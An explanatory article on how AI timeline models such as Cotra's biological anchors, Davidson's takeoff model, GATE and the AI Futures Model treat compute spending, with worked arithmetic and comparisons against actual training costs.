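# Exogenous and endogenous AI spending in timeline models

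## What exogenous and endogenous spending mean in a timeline model

A timeline model of artificial intelligence (AI) is a quantitative model that estimates when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Many of these models forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some are based on computing power. Training a large AI system takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, called FLOPs, and performance tends to improve predictably as that number grows. A compute-based model projects how much computation developers will be able to buy each year and forecasts the year when that will be enough to train a system with the stated ability.

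In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, based on the number of operations a human brain performs each second, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040 (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). More detailed models start with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", which had a median date of about 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's work, and in 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI published *GATE* (2025), which models AI and the world economy together.

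Computation costs money, so every one of these models needs a path for spending. Spending is exogenous if the modeller sets that path before the model runs, and endogenous if it responds to what AI can do, what it earns or how fast the economy grows. How much this choice changes the forecast date is a separate question from which treatment comes closest to the way companies actually invest. An unrealistic spending path may barely affect the date if most of the progress comes from something other than spending.

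### How a compute-based model produces a date

Cotra's model has two parts, according to a summary by Epoch AI. The first is the number of FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, which Cotra estimated from six comparisons with biology. The lowest estimate, which equates training with the computation in one human brain from birth to age 32, has a median of about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. The highest, which counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved, is about 10<sup>41</sup>. The second part is affordability, which depends on the price of computation, the efficiency of algorithms and the willingness to spend (the most a developer would spend on compute for one training run in a given year).

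Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes the result as a graph of FLOP against years. Better algorithms lower the FLOP requirement each year, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets increase the size of the largest training run. The model's date is the year the two lines cross. Because the requirement is a probability distribution across many orders of magnitude (factors of ten, or OOMs), the date is a distribution too. Cotra's model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

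The same calculation is easier if the requirement stays fixed and every improvement counts as added supply. Effective compute does this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If algorithms in 2025 need a tenth of the operations that those in 2020 needed, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten in 2020. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an early use of the measure, estimated that effective compute in the largest experiments rose 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018, from a 300,000-fold rise in raw compute and a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

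Reducing everything to one number leaves out data and any new idea that no amount of 2020-style computation could have replaced. Davidson's framework explicitly assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough in 2020 and that later research only reduces that amount.

### The growth identity

Write *E* for the effective compute in the largest training run, *M* for the dollars that go into it, *H* for FLOP per dollar and *S* for algorithmic efficiency. Then

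$$E = M \times H \times S$$

and, taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time,

$$g_E = g_M + g_H + g_S$$

where each *g* is a growth rate. Davidson uses the identity in this form. *GATE* has the same relation from the cost side: a unit of effective compute costs 1/(*H* × *S*) dollars.

The sum is exact only for continuous growth rates. A quantity with continuous rate *g* multiplies by *e<sup>g</sup>* each year, doubles every ln 2/*g* years (about 0.69/*g*) and gains *g*/ln 10 OOMs a year (about *g*/2.3). So a rate of 22% means doubling in roughly three years, 17% in roughly four and 31% in a little over two. Ordinary yearly percentages do not add up this way. Rises of 150%, 50% and 200% sum to 400%, which would be a fivefold increase, but together they multiply the quantity by 2.5 × 1.5 × 3, or 11.25.

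*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives those multiples as the approximate yearly rates of the past decade for hardware spending, compute per dollar and algorithms, and rounds their product down to tenfold a year.

| | Multiple per year | Continuous rate | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
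| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 1.10 | 0.48 |
| Effective compute | 11.25 | 2.42 | 1.05 |

Suppose transformative AI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's largest run, a gap of 4 OOMs. At 1.05 OOMs a year, the gap closes in 3.8 years. If budgets stop growing and the other two trends continue, the rate falls to 0.65 OOMs a year and the gap takes just over 6 years to close. If budgets instead double every two years, it closes in 5 years. When the rates change over time, the modeller adds up the yearly gains until they cover the gap.

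Errors in the other terms also matter, though some matter less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts hardware improvement at about 1.3-fold a year, which lengthens the example from 3.8 years to 4.0. The spending assumption changes the result by more than two years, and would change it by more if the gap were wider. Davidson's calculation for a gap of 4 OOMs, before counting any help that AI gives to research, used an average of only 0.5 OOMs a year and came to eight years.

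### Exogenous and endogenous spending

Spending is exogenous when it follows a path set outside the model, so that *M* depends only on the date and fixed parameters. It is endogenous when other variables in the model determine it, such as capability, revenue or output. One test is to change another input, such as the pace of algorithmic progress, and run the model again. Spending will change only if it is endogenous.

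Exogenous spending can grow steeply, level off, or be based on careful study of past megaprojects. It can even depend on gross domestic product (GDP). Cotra's spending ceiling is a share of GDP, but it is still exogenous because GDP growth is another input that AI in the model cannot change. The same ceiling would be endogenous in a model where automation raises output. Many models combine exogenous and endogenous variables. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical account of Davidson's model, production feeds back into capital, compute and automation, while the labour supply and general productivity follow paths set outside the model.

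Two models can agree about the present and disagree about the future for this reason alone. Take the rates in the table. One model has dollars growing 2.5-fold a year regardless. In the other, spending rises by 0.38% for every 1% rise in effective compute, which economists would call an investment elasticity of 0.38. Then *g<sub>M</sub>* = 0.38 *g<sub>E</sub>*, and the identity becomes

$$g_E = \frac{g_H + g_S}{1 - 0.38}$$

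This gives 2.42, as before, so both models reproduce current growth and both cross 4 OOMs in 3.8 years. (The value 0.38 is illustrative, chosen to make the models match rather than measured.) If the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency halves, the exogenous model takes 4.9 years and the endogenous one takes 6.0, because slower progress also brings in less money. If algorithms instead improve sixfold a year, the higher of the estimates that Genewein and colleagues cite, the exogenous model takes 3.0 years and the endogenous one 2.6. Endogenous spending therefore gives later dates than exogenous spending when progress is slower than the baseline, and gives the earlier dates usually associated with it only when progress is faster.

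Spending can also affect more than one term of the identity. Cotra's three trends are independent of one another, but in Davidson's model and in *GATE*, research budgets drive improvements in chips and algorithms, so a change in investment shifts *g<sub>H</sub>* and *g<sub>S</sub>* along with *g<sub>M</sub>*. Varying only the training budget in such a model will understate the effect of investment.

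### Four ways to model spending

The simplest approach makes spending depend only on the year. In Cotra's model, the budget for the largest run doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Readers can dispute these numbers and see how changing them moves the forecast date. But the budget for 2035 is the same whether AI products have flopped or do half of all office work.

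A modeller can also copy the spending path from company plans or recent trends. Plans for data centres and chip orders already reflect what executives expect AI to earn, so copying them captures some of the real response to returns, but only up to the day the modeller copied them. Trends need a stopping point. If the cost of a training run starts at $1 billion and grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches about $9.5 trillion after ten years, nearly a tenth of the roughly $100 trillion that Davidson takes as world output. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* allows for a slowdown as chip production, investment and energy run into limits. It leaves out automation of chip production and of the wider economy, so more capable AI in that model does not lead to more spending on compute.

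Davidson has spending jump when AI crosses a capability threshold, a moment he calls "wake-up". His best guess for the threshold is the point where AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. Spending is therefore partly endogenous and partly exogenous, because progress inside the model determines when the jump comes, but Davidson largely guesses the growth rates before and after it. He lists his treatment of investment as a limitation, calling it "hacky assumptions" that leave out investors' incentives.

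In *GATE*, incentives alone determine spending. A hypothetical social planner, who makes decisions for the whole economy, chooses saving and investment to maximise the present value of consumption over time. Spending in any year therefore depends on what AI will be able to do later, and investment can come well before the returns. The baseline version gives the planner perfect foresight, which no real investor has. The model also leaves out competition between companies, since Epoch AI chose a planner partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about market structure.

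### Run costs, company budgets and capital expenditure

"AI spending" can mean at least three different sums. The narrowest is the cost of one training run, the *M* of the identity. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* treats this cost as an indicator of how much a developer is willing to spend, which raw FLOP cannot show because computation keeps getting cheaper. A developer's total compute budget is broader, since it also covers experiments, smaller models and inference (running finished models for users). The broadest of the three is industry capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. News reports mostly quote capex. Cotra's schedule covers the cost of a run, while the planner in *GATE* allocates a sum broader still than capex, including chip factories and research.

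A company's spending on chips can be much larger than the cost of its largest training run. For example, if a company buys $10 billion of chips that last four years, a year's use of them costs $2.5 billion, excluding electricity and staff. If its largest training run uses half of the chips for four months, the run costs about $0.4 billion, one twenty-fourth of the purchase price.

The meaning of "willingness to spend" also varies. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a breakdown in which the phrase covers company spending on chips and data centres, and a separate factor, the length of the training run, converts that spending into compute for one model. Leaving that factor out means assuming that run length never changes.

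The wider budget also affects the date through algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) separates training compute from experimental compute and makes algorithmic progress depend on the latter. In that model, a developer who keeps the training run the same size but cuts experiments still slows the growth of effective compute.

Davidson links the narrow sum to the wide one by treating the cost of the largest run as worldwide spending on FLOP multiplied by the fraction of the world's FLOP that the run uses. The run's budget therefore grows at the sum of their growth rates. The fraction cannot exceed one, so its contribution has to run out, and Davidson guessed that by 2030 it would have room to rise by only 1 to 2 OOMs. In his summary, he gives the fraction's growth after wake-up both as threefold a year and as a rate of 72%, so it is unclear how fast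 that room would run out. Under his continuous convention, 72% is about a doubling each year, and threefold growth is 110%. One OOM of room lasts 2.1 years at the faster rate and 3.2 years at the slower.

The fraction can also fall, for instance when companies use more of their chips to serve customers. If capex and worldwide spending on compute both rise by 70% in a year while the largest run's share drops by a third, the budget for the largest run grows by only 13%.

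## The fixed schedule in the biological anchors model

If the largest training run can cost *M* billion dollars in year *t*, a simplified version of Cotra's spending schedule is

$$M(t) = \min\left(M_0 \times 2^{(t-2025)/T},\ \ 0.01 \times Y \times 1.03^{\,t-2025}\right)$$

Here *M*<sub>0</sub> is the cost of the largest run in 2025, in billions of 2020 dollars, which Cotra put at 1. *T* is the doubling time in years, and *Y* is the 2025 GDP of the largest national economy, in billions. The budget equals the first term until it reaches the second, which is 1% of a GDP that grows by 3% a year.

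### How Cotra chose the numbers

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's reasoning for each number. Cotra started from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, and guessed that the largest unreleased training run of 2020 was already two to eight times bigger and had cost $2 million to $8 million. She expected a $20 million run by the end of that year and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. A $1 billion run in 2025 would require spending to double about every six months, which she thought consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies like Google. But her milestones include a slowdown after 2021, since getting from $80 million at the end of that year to $1 billion during 2025 takes only one doubling every 10 to 13 months.

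Cotra thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a training run after showing only promising research and very modest commercial value.

For the years after 2025, Cotra asked how much a company would spend if it had already paid for a $1 billion run and foresaw a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. The market value of large technology companies was about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for one risky project, or $100 billion to $500 billion. So she guessed a company could put hundreds of billions into a transformative project by about 2040. Because salaries, data and smaller experiments would make the whole project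 cost two to ten times as much as the final run, she settled on $100 billion for the run itself.

Cotra writes that going from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 implies a doubling time of "about two years". The exact figure is 2.26 years, because a hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings. This rounding helps explain why sources give two different doubling times. Epoch AI's summary, which Cotra gave feedback on, uses two years, as her text does. Hadshar gives 2.5 years as the input to Cotra's model, and reports that Cotra agreed it made sense to treat this as the doubling time from 2025 onwards. One version of the spreadsheet contains the two-year figure, but it looks like a template for readers to fill in, because it weights all six biological anchors equally, while Cotra's best guess gives them weights from 5% to 30%. The best-guess forecast therefore uses 2.5 years rather than the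 two years in the written derivation.

The ceiling comes from two American megaprojects. By Cotra's figures, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years (an average of 0.34% a year), and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years (0.9% a year). Cotra's cap of 1% is above both averages, though it covers only a single training run. She assumes a project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its training run, so a run at the cap would belong to a project costing 2% to 10% of GDP, which makes the cap look more generous still. Applying the same ratio to the two megaprojects' total costs gives a run costing between 0.17% and 1.8% of GDP, and her 1% is in the upper part of that range.

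This ceiling is a judgement about what a society would pay for, and a government could reach it much sooner than the schedule does. Epoch AI considered a US project that spent as large a share of GDP on compute as the Manhattan or Apollo programmes spent at their peak. It concluded that such a project could complete a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, even with limits on electricity. The analysis assumed the political support and funding that Cotra's schedule is meant to forecast.

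The last number, 3% growth, is close to the average for the United States over the past few decades. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to eventually keep pace with GDP. She did not let AI speed up that growth, although transformative AI by her definition would make the economy grow about ten times faster.

### When the ceiling binds

US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. At 3% a year it reaches about $24 trillion in 2025, still at 2020 prices, so the ceiling starts at $240 billion. Setting the two terms of the formula equal gives the number of years until spending reaches the ceiling:

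$$t - 2025 = \frac{\ln 240}{\ln 2 / T - \ln 1.03}$$

This is 17.3 years for a two-year doubling time and 22.1 years for a 2.5-year one.

| Doubling time | Largest run in 2030 | Largest run in 2040 | Ceiling binds | Largest run at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $5.7 billion | $181 billion | 2042 | $400 billion |
| 2.5 years | $4 billion | $64 billion | 2047 | $460 billion |

Neither version gives exactly the $100 billion that Cotra derived for 2040. In the formula, spending growth also slows abruptly at the cap, whereas Hadshar describes the doubling time as lengthening on the way to the cap, so growth in Cotra's model may slow earlier and more gradually.

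Once the ceiling binds, the budget takes 23 years to double. Raising the ceiling to 2% of GDP delays the date when it binds by only two to three years, as does cutting the starting cost to $500 million. Epoch AI instead extrapolated the historical cost of training runs and estimated that the largest run would pass $233 billion (1% of US GDP in 2021) in 2040. This estimate is close to the dates in the table, but it supports them only weakly because its 90% interval ran from 2033 to 2062.

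Growth in spending adds about 2.7 OOMs to affordable compute between 2025 and 2047. Cotra estimated in 2020 that a dollar would buy 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2025. In the version where the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, a training run at the spending ceiling in 2047 would have about 8.5 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, compared with about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> if the budget had stayed at $1 billion. The larger figure is close to 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, the median requirement under one of Cotra's middle anchors, which assumes a neural network about as computationally powerful as the brain and training on short tasks. Better algorithms would lower the requirement with either budget.

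### Does the schedule already include a response to AI's promise?

If a modeller keeps Cotra's schedule as a baseline and adds a term that raises spending as AI improves, one objection is that the baseline already includes this response, so the modeller would be counting it twice. This objection holds only if Cotra's numbers assume that developers respond to an incentive, the added term represents the same response, and the overlap is large enough to matter.

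Cotra's text clearly supports the first of these for 2025 to 2040. She wrote that "the possibility of training a transformative model would provide an enormous incentive" and assumed that incentive when she estimated the 2040 budget. She also expected AI companies to become a larger share of the economy if AI progress continued, which would let them borrow more. The rest of the schedule relies less on such incentives. The $1 billion for 2025 depends on excitement about research, and the ceiling is based on government projects that were not funded for profit.

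Whether the added term represents the same response depends on the mechanism. If spending rises because investors expect large profits from transformative AI, the overlap is nearly complete, because Cotra assumed the same thing. A model where sales of AI products pay for the next training run adds something that her numbers only partly include, because she based the borrowing estimate on 2019 balance sheets and allowed for company growth only as a general expectation. A model where AI speeds up GDP growth, or where research budgets improve chips and algorithms, also adds something, since her schedule includes neither effect.

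The overlap can be roughly estimated by comparing Cotra's schedule with a budget that only keeps pace with GDP. Without a special incentive, $1 billion in 2025 would become $1.6 billion in 2040. Cotra's schedule reaches $100 billion, so the incentive accounts for a factor of about 64. Applying that factor a second time would give $6.4 trillion, or 17% of GDP in 2040. Her ceiling would cut this to about $370 billion, reducing the error to a factor of 3.7. The ceiling limits the error much less in the near term, which matters most to anyone who thinks transformative AI could arrive around 2030. In 2030 the ceiling is about $280 billion while the 2.5-year schedule has only $4 billion, so a modeller could overstate spending by up to 70 times before reaching the ceiling.

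The objection is a good reason not to add a response to expected profits on top of Cotra's path. It doesn't apply to a model that replaces the path, as *GATE* does by having its planner choose investment from scratch. It also doesn't make the schedule endogenous, because Cotra built in one fixed amount of response, which suits a future where AI keeps improving and investors stay confident.

A similar overlap affects the model's estimate of how much compute transformative AI requires. Cotra told Filan (2021), in a podcast, that she had reduced the weight on low requirements because of a rough "efficient markets intuition". She thought that if a transformative model cost $1 million to train, somebody would very probably have trained one already. At $30 billion she was indifferent about whether it would have happened, with a sliding scale in between. This adjustment assumes that developers spend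 money when the reward is large enough. A modeller who adds strong incentives to spending, and then lowers the probability of cheap transformative AI again because nobody has built it, would be counting this evidence twice. That mistake would make the forecast too late, while the mistake about spending would make it too early.

### The tournament's much lower path

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected far less spending than Cotra. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on existential risk and related subjects. It asked them to forecast compute spending on the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. About 30 superforecasters answered the questions relevant to Cotra's model. Their median for 2024 was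 $35 million, and Hadshar calculated from their 2024 and 2050 medians that they expected spending to double every 8.4 years.

On the tournament path, the largest training run in 2050 costs about $300 million. Cotra's schedule has reached its ceiling by then and sets spending at about $500 billion, roughly 1,700 times as much. Spending on the tournament path would not reach 1% of US GDP until about 2190.

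Hadshar put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model and left the compute requirements unchanged:

| Inputs | Starting cost | Doubling time of spending | Probability by 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion | 2.5 years | 46% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, median | $35 million | 8.4 years | 20% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | $70 million | 6.7 years | 32% | about 2065 |
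| Superforecasters, most conservative | $10 million | 11.2 years | 7% | after 2100 |

Spending accounts for only part of the 40-year gap between the first two rows, because the other inputs changed too. The superforecasters expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years, against Cotra's 2.5. They were more optimistic about algorithms, expecting the compute requirement to halve every 1.6 years, against her 2 to 3.5. Hadshar found that the doubling time of spending made the biggest difference of the inputs the tournament covered. The experts' forecasts tended to be closer to Cotra's by about an order of magnitude, but most of their inputs produced similar dates. Only their most aggressive set of inputs gave a higher probability than hers, at 51% by 2050.

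Many superforecasters estimated the cost of current training runs and applied a modest multiplier. Some argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting back, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. Those who expected more spending cited competition between rich companies, a possible national megaproject, and the revenue AI would generate. One forecaster thought an AI-driven economic explosion could allow almost unlimited spending. These arguments for higher spending all depend on feedback, and the median forecaster apparently gave them little weight.

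The tournament's spending forecasts fit poorly into Cotra's model because hers assume that developers can see a transformative model ahead and the tournament's do not. The median superforecaster gave transformative AI, which the tournament defined as world output exceeding its previous peak by more than 15% in one year, only a 3.75% chance by 2070. Someone who doubts that transformative AI is within reach can consistently expect small budgets. But Cotra's distribution of requirements includes many cases where a few more doublings of spending would be enough, and in those cases the combined model assumes that companies won't pay for them. Its median of 2090 is therefore hard to read as anybody's forecast, and is more useful as an indication of how much Cotra's date depends on the incentive she assumed.

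The lower path also proved wrong almost at once. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, counting the energy and a share of the hardware cost. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the largest run had passed the median for the end of 2024 more than a year and a half early.

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date from 2050 to 2040. She became slightly more pessimistic about spending, because a market downturn had hit technology companies and a $1 billion training run by 2025 seemed a little less likely. Her estimate for hardware improved by much more, with the compute that a dollar would buy in 2025 rising from 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. She had previously used an outgoing chip as her reference, overlooked the discounts that large companies get, and assumed that training runs used chips less efficiently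 than they now did. Spending that doubles every 2.5 years would take about eight years to grow by the same factor.

### The schedule against actual training costs

Cotra's figure for 2025 seems to have been too high, and her growth rate after 2025 too low. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the cost of the most expensive training run to date, using Epoch AI's database. As of July 2026, that cost was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's. If GPT-4 cost $40 million, the record is about $400 million, or $340 million at 2020 prices. The 2.5-year schedule gives about $1.5 billion for mid-2026, more than four times as much.

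But actual costs are growing much faster than Cotra's schedule, in which the budget grows by only 32% a year after 2025. A tenfold rise between March 2023 and July 2026 is about a doubling every year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). If costs continue to rise two- to 2.4-fold a year, they will overtake the schedule around 2029 or 2030 and reach 1% of US GDP between about 2034 and 2036, roughly a decade before the best-guess schedule reaches its ceiling. It is unclear whether companies could finance such growth for that long.

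All of these costs are outside estimates, and some evidence suggests that the largest runs cost more. A presentation by the investment firm BOND quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying in mid-2024 that models cost about $100 million to train and that some then in training were "more like a billion". If he meant the compute for a final run, Cotra's 2025 figure was about right. But it's unclear from the quotation which costs he included, and two years later Poleg's chart still has no run at $1 billion. Cotra also meant to cover unreleased models, which a public database can easily miss. In 2020 she guessed that these were two to eight times larger than published ones, and a gap of that size today would put the true record between $0.7 billion and $2.7 billion.

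The cost of the largest computing clusters provides another check. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware in Colossus, the most expensive AI supercomputer as of June 2025, cost more than $7 billion. If the chips last four years and a run uses all of them for three months, its share of the hardware cost is about $440 million, which supports an estimate in the hundreds of millions for the final run alone. Denain and Wu, writing after the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public, point out that the final run comes after experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that are never released. Using Cotra's ratio of two to ten between the cost of a project and its final run, a $340 million run would mean a project of $0.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Her $1 billion is a reasonable figure for a whole project in 2025, but she gave it as the cost of the final run.

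Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave a more favourable verdict in 2026. He found that Cotra and Davidson had both been "pretty close" on spending, and that their serious mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when they improved by 200%. His comparison uses growth rates and the broader meaning of willingness to spend, so it doesn't test the $1 billion figure. It also doesn't seem to describe Cotra's schedule after 2025. Alexander says the two forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, which implies about 2.8-fold growth in raw compute after removing algorithmic progress. With spending and price-performance each doubling every 2.5 years, raw compute grows only 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020.

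He is right that the error in algorithms did more damage. A final run that cost a quarter or a fifth of the scheduled amount is a shortfall of about 0.65 OOMs in 2026. The difference between algorithmic progress of 30% and 200% a year is 0.36 OOMs every year, which exceeds that shortfall in less than two years and amounts to a factor of about 150 over the six years from 2020. The two errors also push the forecast in opposite directions. Overestimating the 2025 budget would make the forecast date too early, whereas Cotra's date of 2050 now looks too late to most forecasters. She had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

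## Spending paths taken from company plans and recent trends

Several models published after Davidson's takeoff model still take the path of spending as given, for different reasons. Epoch AI wanted a simple projection of past trends and referred readers to Davidson's work for the economics behind them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concentrates on how AI speeds up software research and treats the supply of chips as an input. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker wanted to know how a slowdown in compute would affect AI's abilities, so they had to choose the path themselves.

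### A trend with a cap

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, from 2023, keeps the structure of Cotra's model but drops the comparisons with biology. It estimates how much compute would make a model's writing hard to distinguish from a human expert's over roughly the length of a scientific paper. Spending is a separate extrapolation with four inputs (the ranges are 80% intervals):

| Input | Value |
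|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run in 2023 | $61 million |
| Growth in that cost | 146% to 246% a year |
| Growth of gross world product (GWP, the output of the whole world economy) | 0.4% to 4.75% a year |
| Largest share of GWP that one run can cost | 0.0137% to 1.46% |

Each simulation draws a growth rate and a cap, then sets the budget for the largest run at

$$M = K\left(1 - e^{-B/K}\right)$$

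where *B* is the budget the trend alone would give and *K* is the cap in dollars. While *B* is small, *M* is almost equal to it. When the trend reaches the cap, the budget is 63% of *K*, and after that it flattens until it grows only as fast as the world economy. With values from the middle of each range, the trend reaches the cap around 2030, at about $190 billion. Cotra's schedule takes until the 2040s to reach its ceiling. The model's median date for transformative AI was 2029, so around the median the cap hardly matters.

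The growth rate matters much more, and Epoch AI changed it in October 2023, a few months after publication. The original range, 34% to 91% a year, was based on the very largest training runs. The new range, shown in the table, is based on all significant runs, whose trend Epoch AI considered a better guide. Actual growth since GPT-4, about 100% a year, falls between the two ranges. Under the new range, the largest run of 2026 would cost between $0.9 billion and $2.5 billion, about two to six times the estimated record.

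Epoch AI also warned that extrapolative models can overstate the probability of very long timelines. The model's 90th percentile is 2084, 55 years after its median. A simulation that draws slow growth and a low cap keeps both for the rest of the century, however capable AI becomes.

### The compute path in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive and how quickly superintelligence will follow. An Automated Coder is AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model takes compute and the size of the human workforce as time series fixed before the simulation starts. Algorithmic efficiency is endogenous because better AI makes research more productive, which improves algorithms and, in turn, the AI. In the growth identity,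 *g<sub>S</sub>* therefore responds to AI progress, while *g<sub>M</sub>* and *g<sub>H</sub>* do not. The model also divides compute between training, experiments and automated coders in fixed percentages, according to a summary published with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that growth in compute and human labour slows the further out its model projects. The group's earlier *Compute Forecast*, written for AI 2027's scenario of rapid AI progress, had the leading company's compute growing 3.4-fold a year until December 2027, from 2.25-fold growth in the world's stock of AI chips and 1.5-fold growth in the company's share. The December 2025 model has slower growth in both compute and staff, which delayed the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, by about one year. Changes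 to how AI speeds up research accounted for about two more years of the five-year difference between the old and new models.

The 2026 updates did not change the spending path. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, added a way to forecast the milestone from AI companies' revenue, which the model calculates from capability. Slower data centre construction therefore reduces forecast revenue, but higher revenue doesn't lead to more data centres in the model. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, noted that nobody had updated the input series since December and that he now expected more capital expenditure than he had then.

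Leaving out this feedback matters most after the Automated Coder arrives, when AI could start to design and produce chips. Halstead thinks including it would make a takeoff of five years or more "quite unlikely". Takeoff here means the time from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He corrects for the omission by hand, giving each simulation a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. In December 2025 his colleague Eli Lifland made a similar adjustment, raising his probability that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because of automation in chip production and the wider economy. These corrections are guesses, but they shorten takeoff, as endogenous spending would.

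### Task length under a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses an explicit company plan. They measure AI ability by time horizon, a metric developed by the research organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which they reconstructed from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, also grew at a steady exponential rate.

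Write *L* for the time horizon, *C* for training compute, *X* for the compute a company uses for experiments and *S* for algorithmic efficiency. The theory has two assumptions. The time horizon depends only on effective compute, so *L* = *F*(*SC*). And experiments drive algorithmic progress, with new ideas becoming harder to find as algorithms improve:

$$g_S \propto \frac{X^{\lambda}}{S^{\beta}}$$

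Here λ is the return to experiments and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. For algorithms to improve at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast, which requires *g<sub>S</sub>* = (λ/β) *g<sub>X</sub>*. While compute is growing as fast as it is now, algorithmic progress settles at this rate within months. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate *g<sub>C</sub>*, then

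$$g_L = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_C$$

where γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from a 1% increase in effective compute. Because *g<sub>L</sub>* and *g<sub>C</sub>* were both steady from 2019 to 2025, the multiplier between them must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Using estimates of 0.95 for λ/β and 0.45 for γ, the multiplier is about 0.9, which fits the historical data, where the two grew at nearly the same rate.

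Slower compute growth has such a large effect here because it means both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. If algorithms improved at the same pace regardless of compute, halving compute growth would reduce time horizon growth by only about a quarter. Adding human researchers to the theory changes the result less. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if OpenAI's research staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would reduce time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

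Testing whether γ is constant requires models that differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. The test used two open families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and most of the time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. On a logarithmic scale, one shared slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, across about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which wastes compute at the largest sizes. After an adjustment for this, the shared slope explained 95%.

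This is reasonable evidence that longer time horizons require proportionally more effective compute, though Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive because it comes from only two families. It doesn't test the assumption that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which accounts for about half of the predicted slowdown. The historical trends can't test that assumption either, because compute, staff and time all increased together.

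The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025, and assumes that compute will keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate afterwards. It also assumes that FLOP per dollar will improve as quickly as it did from 2018 to 2025. On this path, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the historical trend |
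|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

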